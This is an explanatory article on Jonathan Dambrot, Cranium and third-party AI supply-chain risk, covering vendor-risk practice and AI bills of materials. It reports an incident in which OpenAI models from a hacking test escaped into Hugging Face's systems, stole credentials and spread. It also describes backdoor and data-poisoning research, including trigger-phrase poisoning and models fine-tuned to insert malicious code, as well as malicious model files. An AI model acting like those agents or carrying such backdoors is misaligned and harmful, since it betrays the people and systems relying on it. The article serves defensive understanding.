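# Jonathan Dambrot on AI supply chains and third-party AI risk

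## Who is Jonathan Dambrot, and what is third-party risk management?

Jonathan Dambrot is the chief executive of Cranium, which makes software for securing AI systems. He argues that much of a company's AI arrives through its suppliers, and that a company is exposed to risk if it cannot trace that AI. In July 2025, Cranium and the supplier-monitoring firm Supply Wisdom announced Know Your AI, a joint offering for vetting a company's own AI and its suppliers' AI. Dambrot said at the time that a company has to know where the models come from and how they are behaving in real time.

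Dambrot came to this view from third-party risk management, the practice of finding, assessing and monitoring the risks that suppliers and other outside parties bring to an organisation. He worked in the field for well over a decade before he ran an AI company. The field's methods, and existing complaints about them, explain much of what he now proposes for AI.

### From vendor risk to Cranium

Dambrot co-founded Prevalent and was its chief executive. The company sold software that businesses used to assess and monitor their suppliers' security, and in a press release Prevalent (2016) claimed to be monitoring more than 200,000 suppliers. His biographies describe a sale to the investment firm Insight Venture Partners at the end of 2016, but Prevalent announced the deal as a $60 million funding round led by Insight. Eleven days later, an earlier investor, Spring Mountain Capital (2016), announced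 that it had sold its interest in the company to Insight, which is probably why the biographies call the deal a sale. Dambrot left Prevalent in January 2019, according to his KPMG biography.

He also worked for Shared Assessments, a membership body for people who manage supplier risk. According to Shared Assessments, he developed the body of knowledge behind the Certified Third Party Risk Professional certification. He also supported work on a maturity model, a scale on which a company can grade its own vendor-risk programme, and chaired the steering committee. Someone with that background will tend to see a new technology as one more thing that suppliers bring into a company, and that is roughly how Dambrot came to see AI.

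In 2019 he joined KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, to lead its third-party security practice, which was starting to build machine learning into its own work. By his account, the idea for Cranium began there. He told the podcast host Brett, in *AI Security*, that KPMG was putting very sensitive data through models it was developing, that people were making large supply-chain decisions based on the results, and that he could find nobody talking about how to secure any of it. In a 2024 interview, Infinum's *AI Security and Governance*, he similarly said he was using AI to manage third-party risk more efficiently when he saw that the AI itself needed protecting.

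Over a couple of years, Dambrot asked about 100 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of their companies' cyber defences, how they get a view of the machine learning and AI in their own organisations. He never got a positive answer, but he didn't blame them, since they had more pressing things to deal with. This is a founder's recollection of conversations he held while working up a business, and he doesn't list whom he asked or give his exact wording. It is decent evidence that the question was new to security chiefs at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether their lack of visibility was doing any harm.

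Dambrot pitched the idea to KPMG in about 2021. The firm developed it in KPMG Studio, its start-up incubator, and spun it out in spring 2023. According to KPMG's *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023), KPMG and the cybersecurity investor SYN Ventures provided seed money and took minority stakes. Cranium sells what Dambrot recommends, so his statements about how urgently companies need it are also sales talk, whatever their merits.

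Cranium first built tools to find the AI inside a customer's own organisation and to watch for attacks on it. It then added the AI Card, a shareable record of an AI system's security and compliance. Dambrot told Brett that the company later applied the same technology to customers' suppliers. It did so because it found that some industries had no data scientists and only used other people's AI services, so for those firms AI was a third-party risk from the beginning.

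### How the practice works, step by step

When a bank hires an outside firm to run its call centre, customers' account details sit on computers the bank does not control, yet the bank still answers for them. The fullest public description of what the bank should do is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued in 2023. This non-binding guidance starts from the principle that a bank owes the same duties whether it does a job itself or pays someone else to do it.

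The bank begins by listing every outside party it relies on. The regulators define these relationships broadly, so one can exist without a contract or payment. Many organisations draw up this list badly. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated vendor inventories, which undermines every later step.

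Next the bank ranks the suppliers on the list by the harm each could cause. The regulators single out "critical activities", where a supplier's failure could put the bank at significant risk, significantly hurt its customers or damage its finances. The call-centre firm would rank high, unlike the firm that waters the plants. An activity that is critical for one bank may be unimportant to another, so two banks may rank the same supplier differently.

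The customer then investigates the supplier, a step known as due diligence. In most companies this starts with a questionnaire about whether the supplier encrypts its data, who can log in to its systems and how fast it would report a break-in. A careful customer also collects evidence, such as independent auditors' reports, audited accounts and the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. It also asks about the supplier's subcontractors, known as fourth parties, with whom it usually has no contract. If a supplier will not hand over what the bank wants, the regulators advise the bank to write down what is missing and look for the information elsewhere, add safeguards, or pick another supplier.

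The contract turns the findings into obligations. It can give the bank a right to audit the call-centre firm, require the firm to give prompt notice of security breaches and new subcontractors, and let the bank leave without penalty if the firm breaks the rules on subcontracting. Regulators acknowledge that a small bank may win few of these terms from a very large supplier. They tell the bank to work out what risk remains and whether it can accept that risk.

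After signing the contract, the bank continues to monitor the supplier. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* summary of the guidance lists the supplier's business strategy, financial condition, legal compliance and incident response among the things to monitor. When the relationship ends, the bank has to move the work to another firm or bring it in-house, settle what happens to the data the supplier still holds, and protect its customers from harm during the transition.

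American regulators now want to loosen this scheme. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced their proposed replacement for the 2023 text on 11 September 2026. They later extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text still stands. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal would drop the category of critical activities and let banks decide against keeping extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers. The regulators' examples of such suppliers include providers of clerical services, auditing and legal advice. Those examples are awkward for anyone who shares Dambrot's view, because a law firm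 that a bank has left off its inventory can still feed the bank's documents to an AI model.

### What was already wrong with questionnaires

A customer can rarely inspect a supplier's systems itself, and a big company has far too many suppliers to try. Sending a questionnaire is much easier. KPMG's *Third-party security in the year 2030* (2024), published after Dambrot had left the firm, gives roughly this explanation: regulators expected companies to assess their suppliers, the available tools were limited, and a questionnaire was the closest substitute for a real assessment. KPMG does credit questionnaires with making companies aware of the problem and giving them a common baseline.

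The basic weakness of a form is that its answers are self-attestations, a supplier's own statements that it meets requirements, with no outside check. *Five Key Considerations for Avoiding Complacency in Third-Party Security Management and Monitoring*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, calls the answers subjective and urges customers to demand evidence and read it. Security certificates don't fully solve this problem. ISACA cites recent breaches at organisations that held them, and advises treating a certificate as a sign of effort and intention.

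Honest suppliers give bad answers too. In a 2023 paper, KPMG complained that companies send everyone the same form, so many questions are irrelevant, and that the person who fills it in often doesn't know the subject. People misread questions, which makes the risk rating wrong. Even perfect answers describe only a single moment. A supplier can complete the form truthfully in January and move its data to a new subcontractor in February, and the customer may not find out until it sends the next form.

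The customer also learns little from the result. According to KPMG, assessments often produce only a pass or fail grade that isn't tied to how much a failure by the supplier would harm the customer, and the staff involved come to see the process as box-checking. KPMG sells consulting in this field, so it has an interest in calling the old way obsolete. But the bank regulators, who don't have that commercial interest, use almost the same language in their 2026 proposal, saying they want to move away from "check-the-box exercises".

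Dambrot was arguing for continuous monitoring of suppliers well before he worked on AI security. In 2016 Prevalent was already saying that companies assessed their suppliers by hand and too slowly, and it offered continuous monitoring as the solution. It also ran a shared database of supplier assessments so that each customer did not have to start from scratch. In 2018 he recorded a podcast episode on the move from questionnaires to continuous monitoring, which Chartable lists as *Point-in-Time Assessments Are the Past, Continuous Monitoring Is the Future*. His advice to monitor suppliers' AI continuously therefore extends a position he already held. That counts somewhat in its favour, since he did not invent it to sell an AI product, though he had a monitoring product to sell then too.

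### The parts of an AI system that come from outside

The AI supply chain is all the outside data, models, software, services and firms that an AI system depends on. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2025), divides it into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An AI bill of materials, or AI BOM, is a structured list of these parts for one system.

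Suppose an insurer wants a tool that reads claims and sorts them by urgency. The insurer needs training data, the examples a model learns from, and may buy or download some of it. The supplier could have corrupted that data to make the model misbehave, which is called data poisoning.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so the insurer will more likely start from one that somebody else has trained. It then acquires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can get them from a model hub, a public site where people publish and download models and datasets. The best known, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, often without access to the training data. Even if the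 insurer tests such a model extensively, it can miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The insurer may also have nobody to send a questionnaire to, since a download needs no contract and the uploader may be a stranger.

To run the model, the insurer needs software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people write and update. It could instead send each claim over the internet to a provider's model and get an answer back. The insurer then never holds the weights, and the provider can change the model without the insurer doing anything. Dambrot told Infinum that such third-party AI services are often "more of a black box", and that examining them takes different techniques than examining a system whose training is known.

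The insurer may also start using AI without building anything. The vendor of its claims software adds an AI assistant in a routine update, and the assistant runs on a model that the vendor rents from another company. That company is now the insurer's fourth party. The insurer's list of suppliers still shows the vendor with the same name and risk rank as last year, and the vendor's old answers about passwords and encryption may all still be true.

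Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026), which has no product to sell, found the same difficulty even in organisations that run their own AI. It found that they rely increasingly on open-source libraries, cloud services and third-party models outside their direct control. This makes it hard to establish provenance, the record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it, or to say who is accountable when something fails. For companies that buy AI from others, ASD recommends turning the known risks into questions and requirements for the vendor. The buyer is then relying on a questionnaire again, and the vendor may be unable to answer questions about a model it did not make.

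## What new exposure does Dambrot say AI brings?

Dambrot's public statements on this question are brief, and two of them came with a product launch. Cranium introduced the AI Card in June 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Cranium launches AI Card to streamline compliance and trustworthiness* (2023) quoted his reason for it. He said ChatGPT had made organisations of every size realise that they didn't know where they or their vendors were using AI, or whether any of it was trustworthy.

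Later that year, in the interview with Brett where he called AI a third-party risk even for firms with no data scientists, Dambrot complained of "so much over trust today". He predicted that firms unable to answer basic questions about their AI and its supply chain would have a problem within months, partly because he expected new regulations by then.

By July 2025, when he announced Know Your AI, Dambrot's concern had shifted to the suppliers' models. He said companies are "exposed" if they don't know where those models come from or how they are behaving. The press release from Cranium and its partner lists the dangers as models of unclear origin, attacks on models, and dependence on unmanaged models.

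These statements describe different gaps in a company's knowledge. A company can know which AI model its supplier uses without knowing who trained it or on what data. A company that knows all of this can still be surprised by how the model behaves. The claim that companies are exposed is close to true by definition, because any company that depends on something it can't inspect is exposed in that sense. It is harder to determine how often that exposure leads to harm.

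Dambrot says little about how the harm would occur. He mentions data poisoning and backdoors only in passing, in both his 2023 and 2024 interviews. He told Infinum that companies sometimes build with open-source models, and that Cranium adapts some for its own product. He doesn't discuss model hubs or the risks of downloading weights trained by a stranger in either interview. The detailed case about downloads comes from security researchers, not from him.

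### AI inside a vendor's product

Dambrot talks most about AI that reaches a company through its vendors. He told Infinum in 2024 that nearly every application was getting AI features, and that much of this had happened within a year, before some companies had any rules for it. Gartner's *Ask the Analyst*, a notice for a session on third-party risk, similarly says that vendors add or change AI in their products, often without telling the customer. Gartner sells advice on the problem and the notice gives no figures, so the notice is better evidence of what clients worry about than of how often this happens.

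The new feature may send the customer's data to a company the customer has never assessed. It may also make mistakes. Dambrot's examples are a Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for a dollar, and Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. Both companies trusted their public chatbots too much and had to answer for the result. Neither failure required a poisoned model. Dambrot doesn't say whether outside vendors supplied the chatbots, but a company would be in the same position if one had.

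The buyer may not notice, like the insurer whose claims software gained an AI assistant in a routine update. A congressional investigation published in November 2026 provides a real example of such a chain. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Anysphere, the owner of the coding platform Cursor, was one of the American companies using Chinese open-weight models. A business whose programmers use Cursor can therefore depend on a Chinese developer it has never dealt with.

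### Models downloaded from a hub

A company that downloads a model from a hub often gets somebody's modified version of a well-known model. Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their makers range from large companies to anonymous hobbyists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already described in *Poison in the Well* how corrupting a shared resource can damage every product that draws on it.

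Two different things can be wrong with a download, and people often confuse them. One is malicious code in the file. Some model file formats can hold program code alongside the weights, and that code runs as soon as someone loads the file. It can steal passwords or let an intruder into the computer. The model itself may work perfectly, or the file may contain no working model. This is ordinary malware, and ordinary defences work against it to some extent. Scanners can detect some of it, and Checkmarx, a software security company, recommends Safetensors, a file format that stores weights without this risk. Checkmarx also found, in older research, that Hugging Face put warnings on files it judged unsafe but still let people download them.

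The other danger is a backdoor in the model's weights. Loading the file does no damage, and a malware scanner finds nothing because the file contains no malicious code. The harm comes later, from what the model writes or does when the backdoor's trigger appears. A safe file format doesn't prevent this, because it stores backdoored weights unchanged.

Criminals have already used malicious files. The AI security firm HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that impersonated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. According to the advisory quoted by longform.social, whoever made the fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a file that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thinks somebody almost certainly inflated the download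 count to make the fake look legitimate, so the count is very weak evidence of how many people were hurt, and popularity is a poor test of whether a download is safe.

The libraries around a model are vulnerable in the same way, and a buyer who examines only the model would miss a compromise in them. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package developers use to connect their software to AI models. The breach potentially exposed 500,000 credentials, and Meta froze its AI data work in response.

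A model's name and documentation aren't reliable evidence of its origin either. Cisco, which has released a tool for tracing models' origins, notes that people can fake the documentation on open repositories and remove or change the details attached to a model. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a related attack. Software often fetches a model by its name on the hub, even after the owner has deleted or transferred it, and an attacker can exploit this. The flaw affected model catalogues at Microsoft and Google as well as thousands of open-source projects. A company could therefore approve a model and later receive something else under the same name.

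Hugging Face itself suffered a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stolen credentials and spread to several internal systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the models had started out inside an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The break-in shows that a dataset can carry an attack on the computer that processes it, and that a hub is one more supplier that intruders can get into. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, so the incident does not show that poisoned models reached customers.

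Backdoors in downloaded weights have so far been research demonstrations. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada took five open-weight models with different designs and trained each one further to insert malicious code when it worked on particular software projects. The models otherwise behaved normally. Mada started from models that other people had trained, so an attacker wouldn't need to corrupt Alibaba or Meta, only to alter a copy of a good model and persuade people to download it.

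### Training data of unknown origin

An attacker can also compromise a model during training, before anyone can download it. A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the public web, where anybody can publish. If someone plants documents that pair a trigger phrase with some behaviour, the model can learn that pairing, so data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data. That assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned data. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

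They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

One hundred documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse writing, and the models' scores rose by more than 200.

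This is strong evidence that a large dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, but weaker evidence about the models that companies buy. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and not very useful to a criminal. The attacker also has to get the documents into the developer's training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle, and the backdoor has to survive any later training and defences. In a separate experiment, the team planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

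In the same paper, Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a job. They made a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although the researchers say the practicality of this is less well studied. These contractors are suppliers, so a vendor-risk team would at least know how to begin asking about them.

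Ordinary testing can miss all of this because testers don't know the trigger. In the language-switching experiment, even phrases that closely resembled the trigger usually did not activate the backdoor.

### Chinese models in American companies

In their 20 November report on the investigation that named Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies in the study, had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. As IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes, spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. A vendor-risk team that finds suppliers through contracts and invoices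 would also miss these developers.

The companies had good commercial reasons to use Chinese models. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the two committee chairmen acknowledged that these models can perform competitively, cost less and be easier to customise. Their November report adds that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

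Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They worry more about dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The committees also warn that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The Republican chairmen want the country to build an American alternative, and they compare the models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that the three companies broke the law in the parts of the report it reviewed.

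Downloading a model can even reduce a company's exposure to third parties. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial AI services blocked the attack data because their safety filters misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so it did not have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials to a third party. A buyer who avoids open-weight models because of their uncertain origins may end up sending sensitive data to an outside provider.

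The most serious fear about Chinese models is a deliberate backdoor. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary that backdoors "may be embedded" in them and that audits give only limited assurance, according to Semafor. The experiments by Mada and by Souly and colleagues make this technically plausible. But Semgrep, which sells security software and so has no reason to play down the danger, concedes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Semgrep also says nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only somewhat reassuring.

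The House investigation also complicates Dambrot's description of companies that don't know what they are running. DoorDash could tell investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it could state the cost of the ones it used. Airbnb knew which models it had and where they ran. Both are technology companies whose engineers chose the models themselves. Dambrot's description fits their business customers better, since those customers would have to rely on the companies for this information.

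## How does Dambrot apply vendor-risk practice to AI?

Dambrot keeps the routine of vendor risk but adapts its steps to AI. Instead of listing its suppliers, a company searches for AI already in use, and it monitors continuously rather than reviewing periodically. It inspects its suppliers' AI with the same tools it uses on its own ("we turn it on its head", Dambrot told Brett in 2023).

To complete the list, an organisation has to search for AI, because it often arrives without a contract or an invoice. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American healthcare coalition, explains how in its April 2026 guide. A hospital can watch its network for connections to known AI services, look for AI packages in its software inventory, and compare its medical devices with the regulator's public list of devices that contain AI. The council says many organisations that do this find AI that nobody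 reviewed, because it came in a firmware update or as a new feature in a records system.

Searching works much less well on a supplier. If a supplier's servers send the hospital's data to another company's model, the hospital can't detect this from its own network. It has to ask the supplier, or persuade it to run a scan. In Cranium's customer case study, *How a leading Global Financial Services organization exposed critical AI vulnerabilities*, the vendors used the scanning tool themselves. A scan therefore depends on the supplier's cooperation, as a questionnaire does, though it is probably harder to fudge.

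AI strengthens Dambrot's old case for continuous monitoring. The council says vendors update AI more often than ordinary software. A model can also get worse without an update because the data it receives no longer resembles its training data, a problem called drift. The council still wants a full reassessment every year or at contract renewal, alongside continuous monitoring.

### Know Your AI

Know Your AI was Dambrot's most explicit attempt to turn all this into one product. In the July 2025 announcement, Cranium was to contribute its AI security tools, and Supply Wisdom its live information about suppliers' finances, operations and cyber risks. The companies promised four functions:

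- **Mapping:** tracing the AI embedded in products, where the models and training data came from, and where the customer or supplier uses them.
- **Monitoring and testing:** watching internal and third-party AI continuously, and attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses.
- **Assessing vendors:** using live supplier information and alerts to judge the risk of each vendor's models.
- **Setting standards:** establishing rules for responsible AI that cover internal and external systems.

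The testing function is the hardest to extend to suppliers. A company can attack its own chatbot freely, but it needs permission to attack a vendor's, and the announcement didn't cover how customers would get it. Even the council's sample contract, written to protect hospitals, bars the customer from reverse engineering the product or trying to extract its model. Customers might also learn from the supplier information that a vendor is running out of money, but they are unlikely to learn that it has just replaced its model.

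The companies opened early access in July 2025, planned a release for the last quarter of that year and expected broader availability in early 2026. Neither company appears to have announced a release, so it is unclear whether either plan was carried out. Cranium's later publicity uses other names. Its *Full Visibility and Control for Enterprise AI* (2026), a product sheet from March, advertises a way to find AI across a customer's "vendor ecosystem" but does not mention Know Your AI. In May, Cranium bought Aiceberg, a company that secures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

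In August, Cranium and the cybersecurity firm ISTARI launched a managed service on Cranium's platform. The service lists, ranks, tests and monitors a client's AI, including third-party products, according to *Istari launches AI security managed operations with Cranium* (Lagonsin, 2026). Cranium therefore sells much of what Know Your AI promised, even if it no longer uses the name. None of these later announcements mentions Supply Wisdom, and Cranium and Supply Wisdom don't seem to have published any results from their joint product.

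### How far the banking comparison holds

The name "Know Your AI" comes from "Know Your Customer", the checks that banks make to keep out money launderers. A bank has to establish who a customer is, judge how risky that customer is, and keep watching the account for suspicious activity. Know Your AI would apply the same routine to a model, including the continued monitoring, which matters to Dambrot.

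But banks check their customers because the law requires it and regulators can fine a bank that doesn't, whereas nobody has to buy Know Your AI. Financial firms do face rules about their suppliers, and KPMG's *2026 global third-party risk management survey* (2026) lists many of them, including the European Union's DORA. The American guidance on that list is non-binding, though, and lawmakers are still working out how existing rules apply to AI. In July 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the public 54 questions about this, some on third-party providers, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*.

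A company vetting an AI supplier also lacks the bargaining power that a bank has over someone opening an account. The applicant wants the account and probably won't get it without acceptable identification. The company is the one asking for the AI product, and a large supplier can refuse to answer its questions and still have plenty of customers. Models also have no equivalent of a passport, since anyone can fake a model's name and documentation on a hub.

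### An invented bank buys a chat tool

In an invented example, a bank buys a customer-service tool that answers questions about fees and disputed card payments and can look up customers' accounts. To build it, the vendor downloaded a stranger's modified copy of a well-known open-weight model from a model hub, then trained that copy further on old support conversations.

**Listing.** The bank adds the vendor to its inventory. If it follows the Health Sector Coordinating Council's model policy, whoever requests the contract must also state whether the product uses AI. The bank then knows the tool contains a model, but not which one. Searching its own network wouldn't identify the model, because the tool runs on the vendor's servers.

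The council ranks AI from low to critical by how much harm a failure could do. Its examples come from healthcare, but the method is easy to apply to banking. A tool that drafts replies to a bank's customers might rank as medium if staff check every reply before it goes out, but it would rank as high if it rejected customers' disputes automatically. The rank depends on the job the model does, and the ISTARI service also ranks uses of AI rather than individual models.

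The bank uses the ranking to decide how much effort to spend on this vendor. That matters because, according to KPMG, some companies try to screen tens of thousands of vendors when perhaps 10 to 20 percent pose higher risks. But the rank can quickly go out of date. The vendor might add a feature that lets the tool issue refunds, even if the bank buys nothing new.

The bank asks which model the tool uses, who has altered it, what data went into it and how the vendor tested it. A good vendor can name the model it downloaded, describe its own training data and hand over its test results, but it doesn't know what the stranger did to the model. The bank can't find out by asking the stranger, who has no contract with anyone and no reason to reply.

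At this point a longer questionnaire is useless, but the bank has learned where the vendor's knowledge stops. It can accept the risk, ask the vendor to start again from the original developer's release, or run its own tests, which could still miss a backdoor.

The bank would be worse off if it had downloaded the model itself, because it would have no vendor to hold responsible. The council's guide covers vendor products and leaves AI that an organisation develops itself to a separate framework.

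At the **contract** stage, the bank learns little immediately but gains a right to later information, such as notice of changes. The council's sample terms require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of planned updates, including model changes, and let the customer test each update first and reject it if it fails. The council also recommends that vendors list the outside models and data providers they use, report any changes, and impose the same security duties on their own suppliers.

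These terms bind only the vendor. If the vendor starts sending difficult questions to a commercial AI provider, that provider becomes the bank's fourth party and has no obligation to answer the bank's inquiries. The bank can put pressure on the vendor, but the vendor may be too small a customer to influence a very large provider.

Customers of Vercel, which hosts websites for hundreds of thousands of companies, were in a similar position in April 2026. Day writes in *The Party of Three Nobody Wanted to Attend* that attackers got into Vercel through Context.ai, an AI assistant that a Vercel employee used. They reached source code, employee records and the keys that programs use to connect to each other. A customer who had asked Vercel about the AI in its product would probably not have heard about Context.ai, because the assistant wasn't part of the product.

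**Monitoring.** Once the tool is running, the bank can ask it the same few hundred questions every week and compare the answers. The vendor may replace the model without changing the contract, price or product name, but the answers may change enough for the bank to notice. The bank can also check its security settings after each update, because the council warns that updates sometimes reset them.

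Vendor-risk practice can work for a changed model if the bank treats the change as a reason for a new review, as the council's policy does. It works poorly if the vendor rents the model from a provider that updates it without notice, because the vendor can't warn the bank and the bank has to rely on its own weekly questions.

### Does AI need new methods?

In this dispute, HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, sees nothing fundamentally new about AI vendors. Its *What Should You Require from AI Vendors?* says that "AI vendor risk is still vendor risk" and that customers still have to work out what risk they inherit and get evidence that the vendor controls it. HITRUST adds that a general security report may not cover AI and recommends that customers require its own AI certification, so its position suits its business.

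*AI Vendor Risk*, a July 2026 article from the American law firm Holland & Hart, gives similar advice, though the firm has no certificate to sell. It advises companies to add AI questions and contract terms to their existing reviews instead of building a separate process. It also warns that reviewing vendors one at a time can miss the risk that several of them depend on the same model. The invented bank's chat tool, fraud detector and coding assistant could all be based on the same flawed model, even though each vendor passed its review. The bank would have to group its suppliers by model to see this.

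Gözüküçük-Ugurlu argues in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains* that traditional vendor reviews are proving inadequate. Companies add a few AI questions to their checklists without asking whether their purchasing staff understand AI well enough to judge the answers. Most vetting relies on vendors' declarations and good faith, and customers find it nearly impossible to verify what vendors tell them. This support for Dambrot is not fully independent, because Gözüküçük-Ugurlu works at the consulting firm Protiviti, which has a partnership with Cranium, according to Protiviti's *Cranium*.

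The criticism is fair, but most of it applies to any supplier, and vendor-risk specialists were making it about questionnaires before AI became the concern. Gözüküçük-Ugurlu also concedes that auditing every vendor's AI in depth would be costly and impractical. A vendor-risk manager would be familiar with the proposed remedies, which include continuous monitoring, independent audits where feasible and less reliance on any one provider. Dooshima Dabo'Adzuana, a member of the IT auditors' association, took a position between the two sides at a 2025 conference. ISACA's *Six Steps for Third-Party AI Risk Management* (2025) reports her view that the goals are the same but traditional models are no longer enough.

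The Health Sector Coordinating Council also combines the two positions, calling its process an "enhancement to, not a replacement of" ordinary vendor review but saying traditional models can't adequately address AI's risks. Like Dambrot, it recommends searching for AI, asking vendors for an AI BOM, looking into those vendors' suppliers and monitoring the product after purchase.

The council is more cautious than Cranium about adopting AI. It tells hospitals to ask whether a job needs AI before they look at vendors, and its model policy keeps AI features in purchased software switched off until a committee has reviewed them. Cranium promises customers that it will speed up their use of AI. Because it sells AI monitoring, it has little reason to recommend leaving a feature off, even though that is often the easiest way to avoid the feature's risks.

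Extending the old reviews seems right for most purchases, where the vendor knows the answers and a contract can require it to give them. It isn't enough for the stranger's model in the invented example, which someone with technical skill would have to examine directly. Many companies would also be extending weak programmes. In KPMG's survey of 851 professionals, only 15 percent of leaders had high confidence in the data behind their vendor-risk programmes, though KPMG has a commercial interest in that finding.

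## What remedies does Dambrot propose, and do they work?

Dambrot's company, Cranium, sells three main tools for the problem he describes, and they aren't equally useful. The AI BOM lists what a system contains, adversarial testing involves attacking the system to find weaknesses, and the AI Card packages the results for others to read. Cranium's product sheet presents them as steps in one process, which ends with a company sharing security and compliance data with its partners.

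### The AI bill of materials

The idea comes from software. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and a software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists them. Moyle (2024), in *Are AI BOMs the Future?*, compares it to a food label that tells someone with an allergy what is in the box. One of Moyle's examples is Log4j, a very common component with a serious flaw that came to light in 2021. Companies had to ask every supplier whether its products contained Log4j, and the suppliers had to ask their own suppliers. With an SBOM for each product, companies could have searched the lists for Log4j instead.

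An AI BOM adds models and datasets to the list. Cranium produces one by scanning code. Its CodeSensor tool uses language models to find the AI components in code repositories, according to Carahsoft's *Cranium Solutions for the Public Sector*. Code can show which model a program loads, but usually not what data a third party used to train it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers a practical proposal for what the list should contain in *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). The list would record the name, version, supplier and licence of each model and dataset, along with a way to check that nobody has altered it, such as a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes). It would also name each model's original developer and the models it descends from, and include a full SBOM. Friedman led the US government's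 work on SBOMs, so he is an advocate, but he also knows where that effort stalled.

The vendor of the invented bank's customer-service tool might supply something like this, with equally invented details:

| Part | What the vendor records | What the vendor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | FeeHelper 2.1, trained by the vendor; hash of the current weights | – |
| Model it started from | Modified copy of a well-known open-weight model, from a model hub; licence; hash of the download | Who uploaded it, and what they changed |
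| Uploader's training data | No information | Name, origin and contents |
| Vendor's training data | 40,000 support conversations, 2023 to 2025; confidential; names removed | Whether any personal details remain |
| Software | Library that runs the model, with its version; full SBOM attached | – |
| Outside services | Cloud host; connection to the bank's account records | The host's own subcontractors |

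The right-hand column may be the most useful. Friedman and Leiserson call such gaps "known unknowns" and want vendors to record them explicitly.

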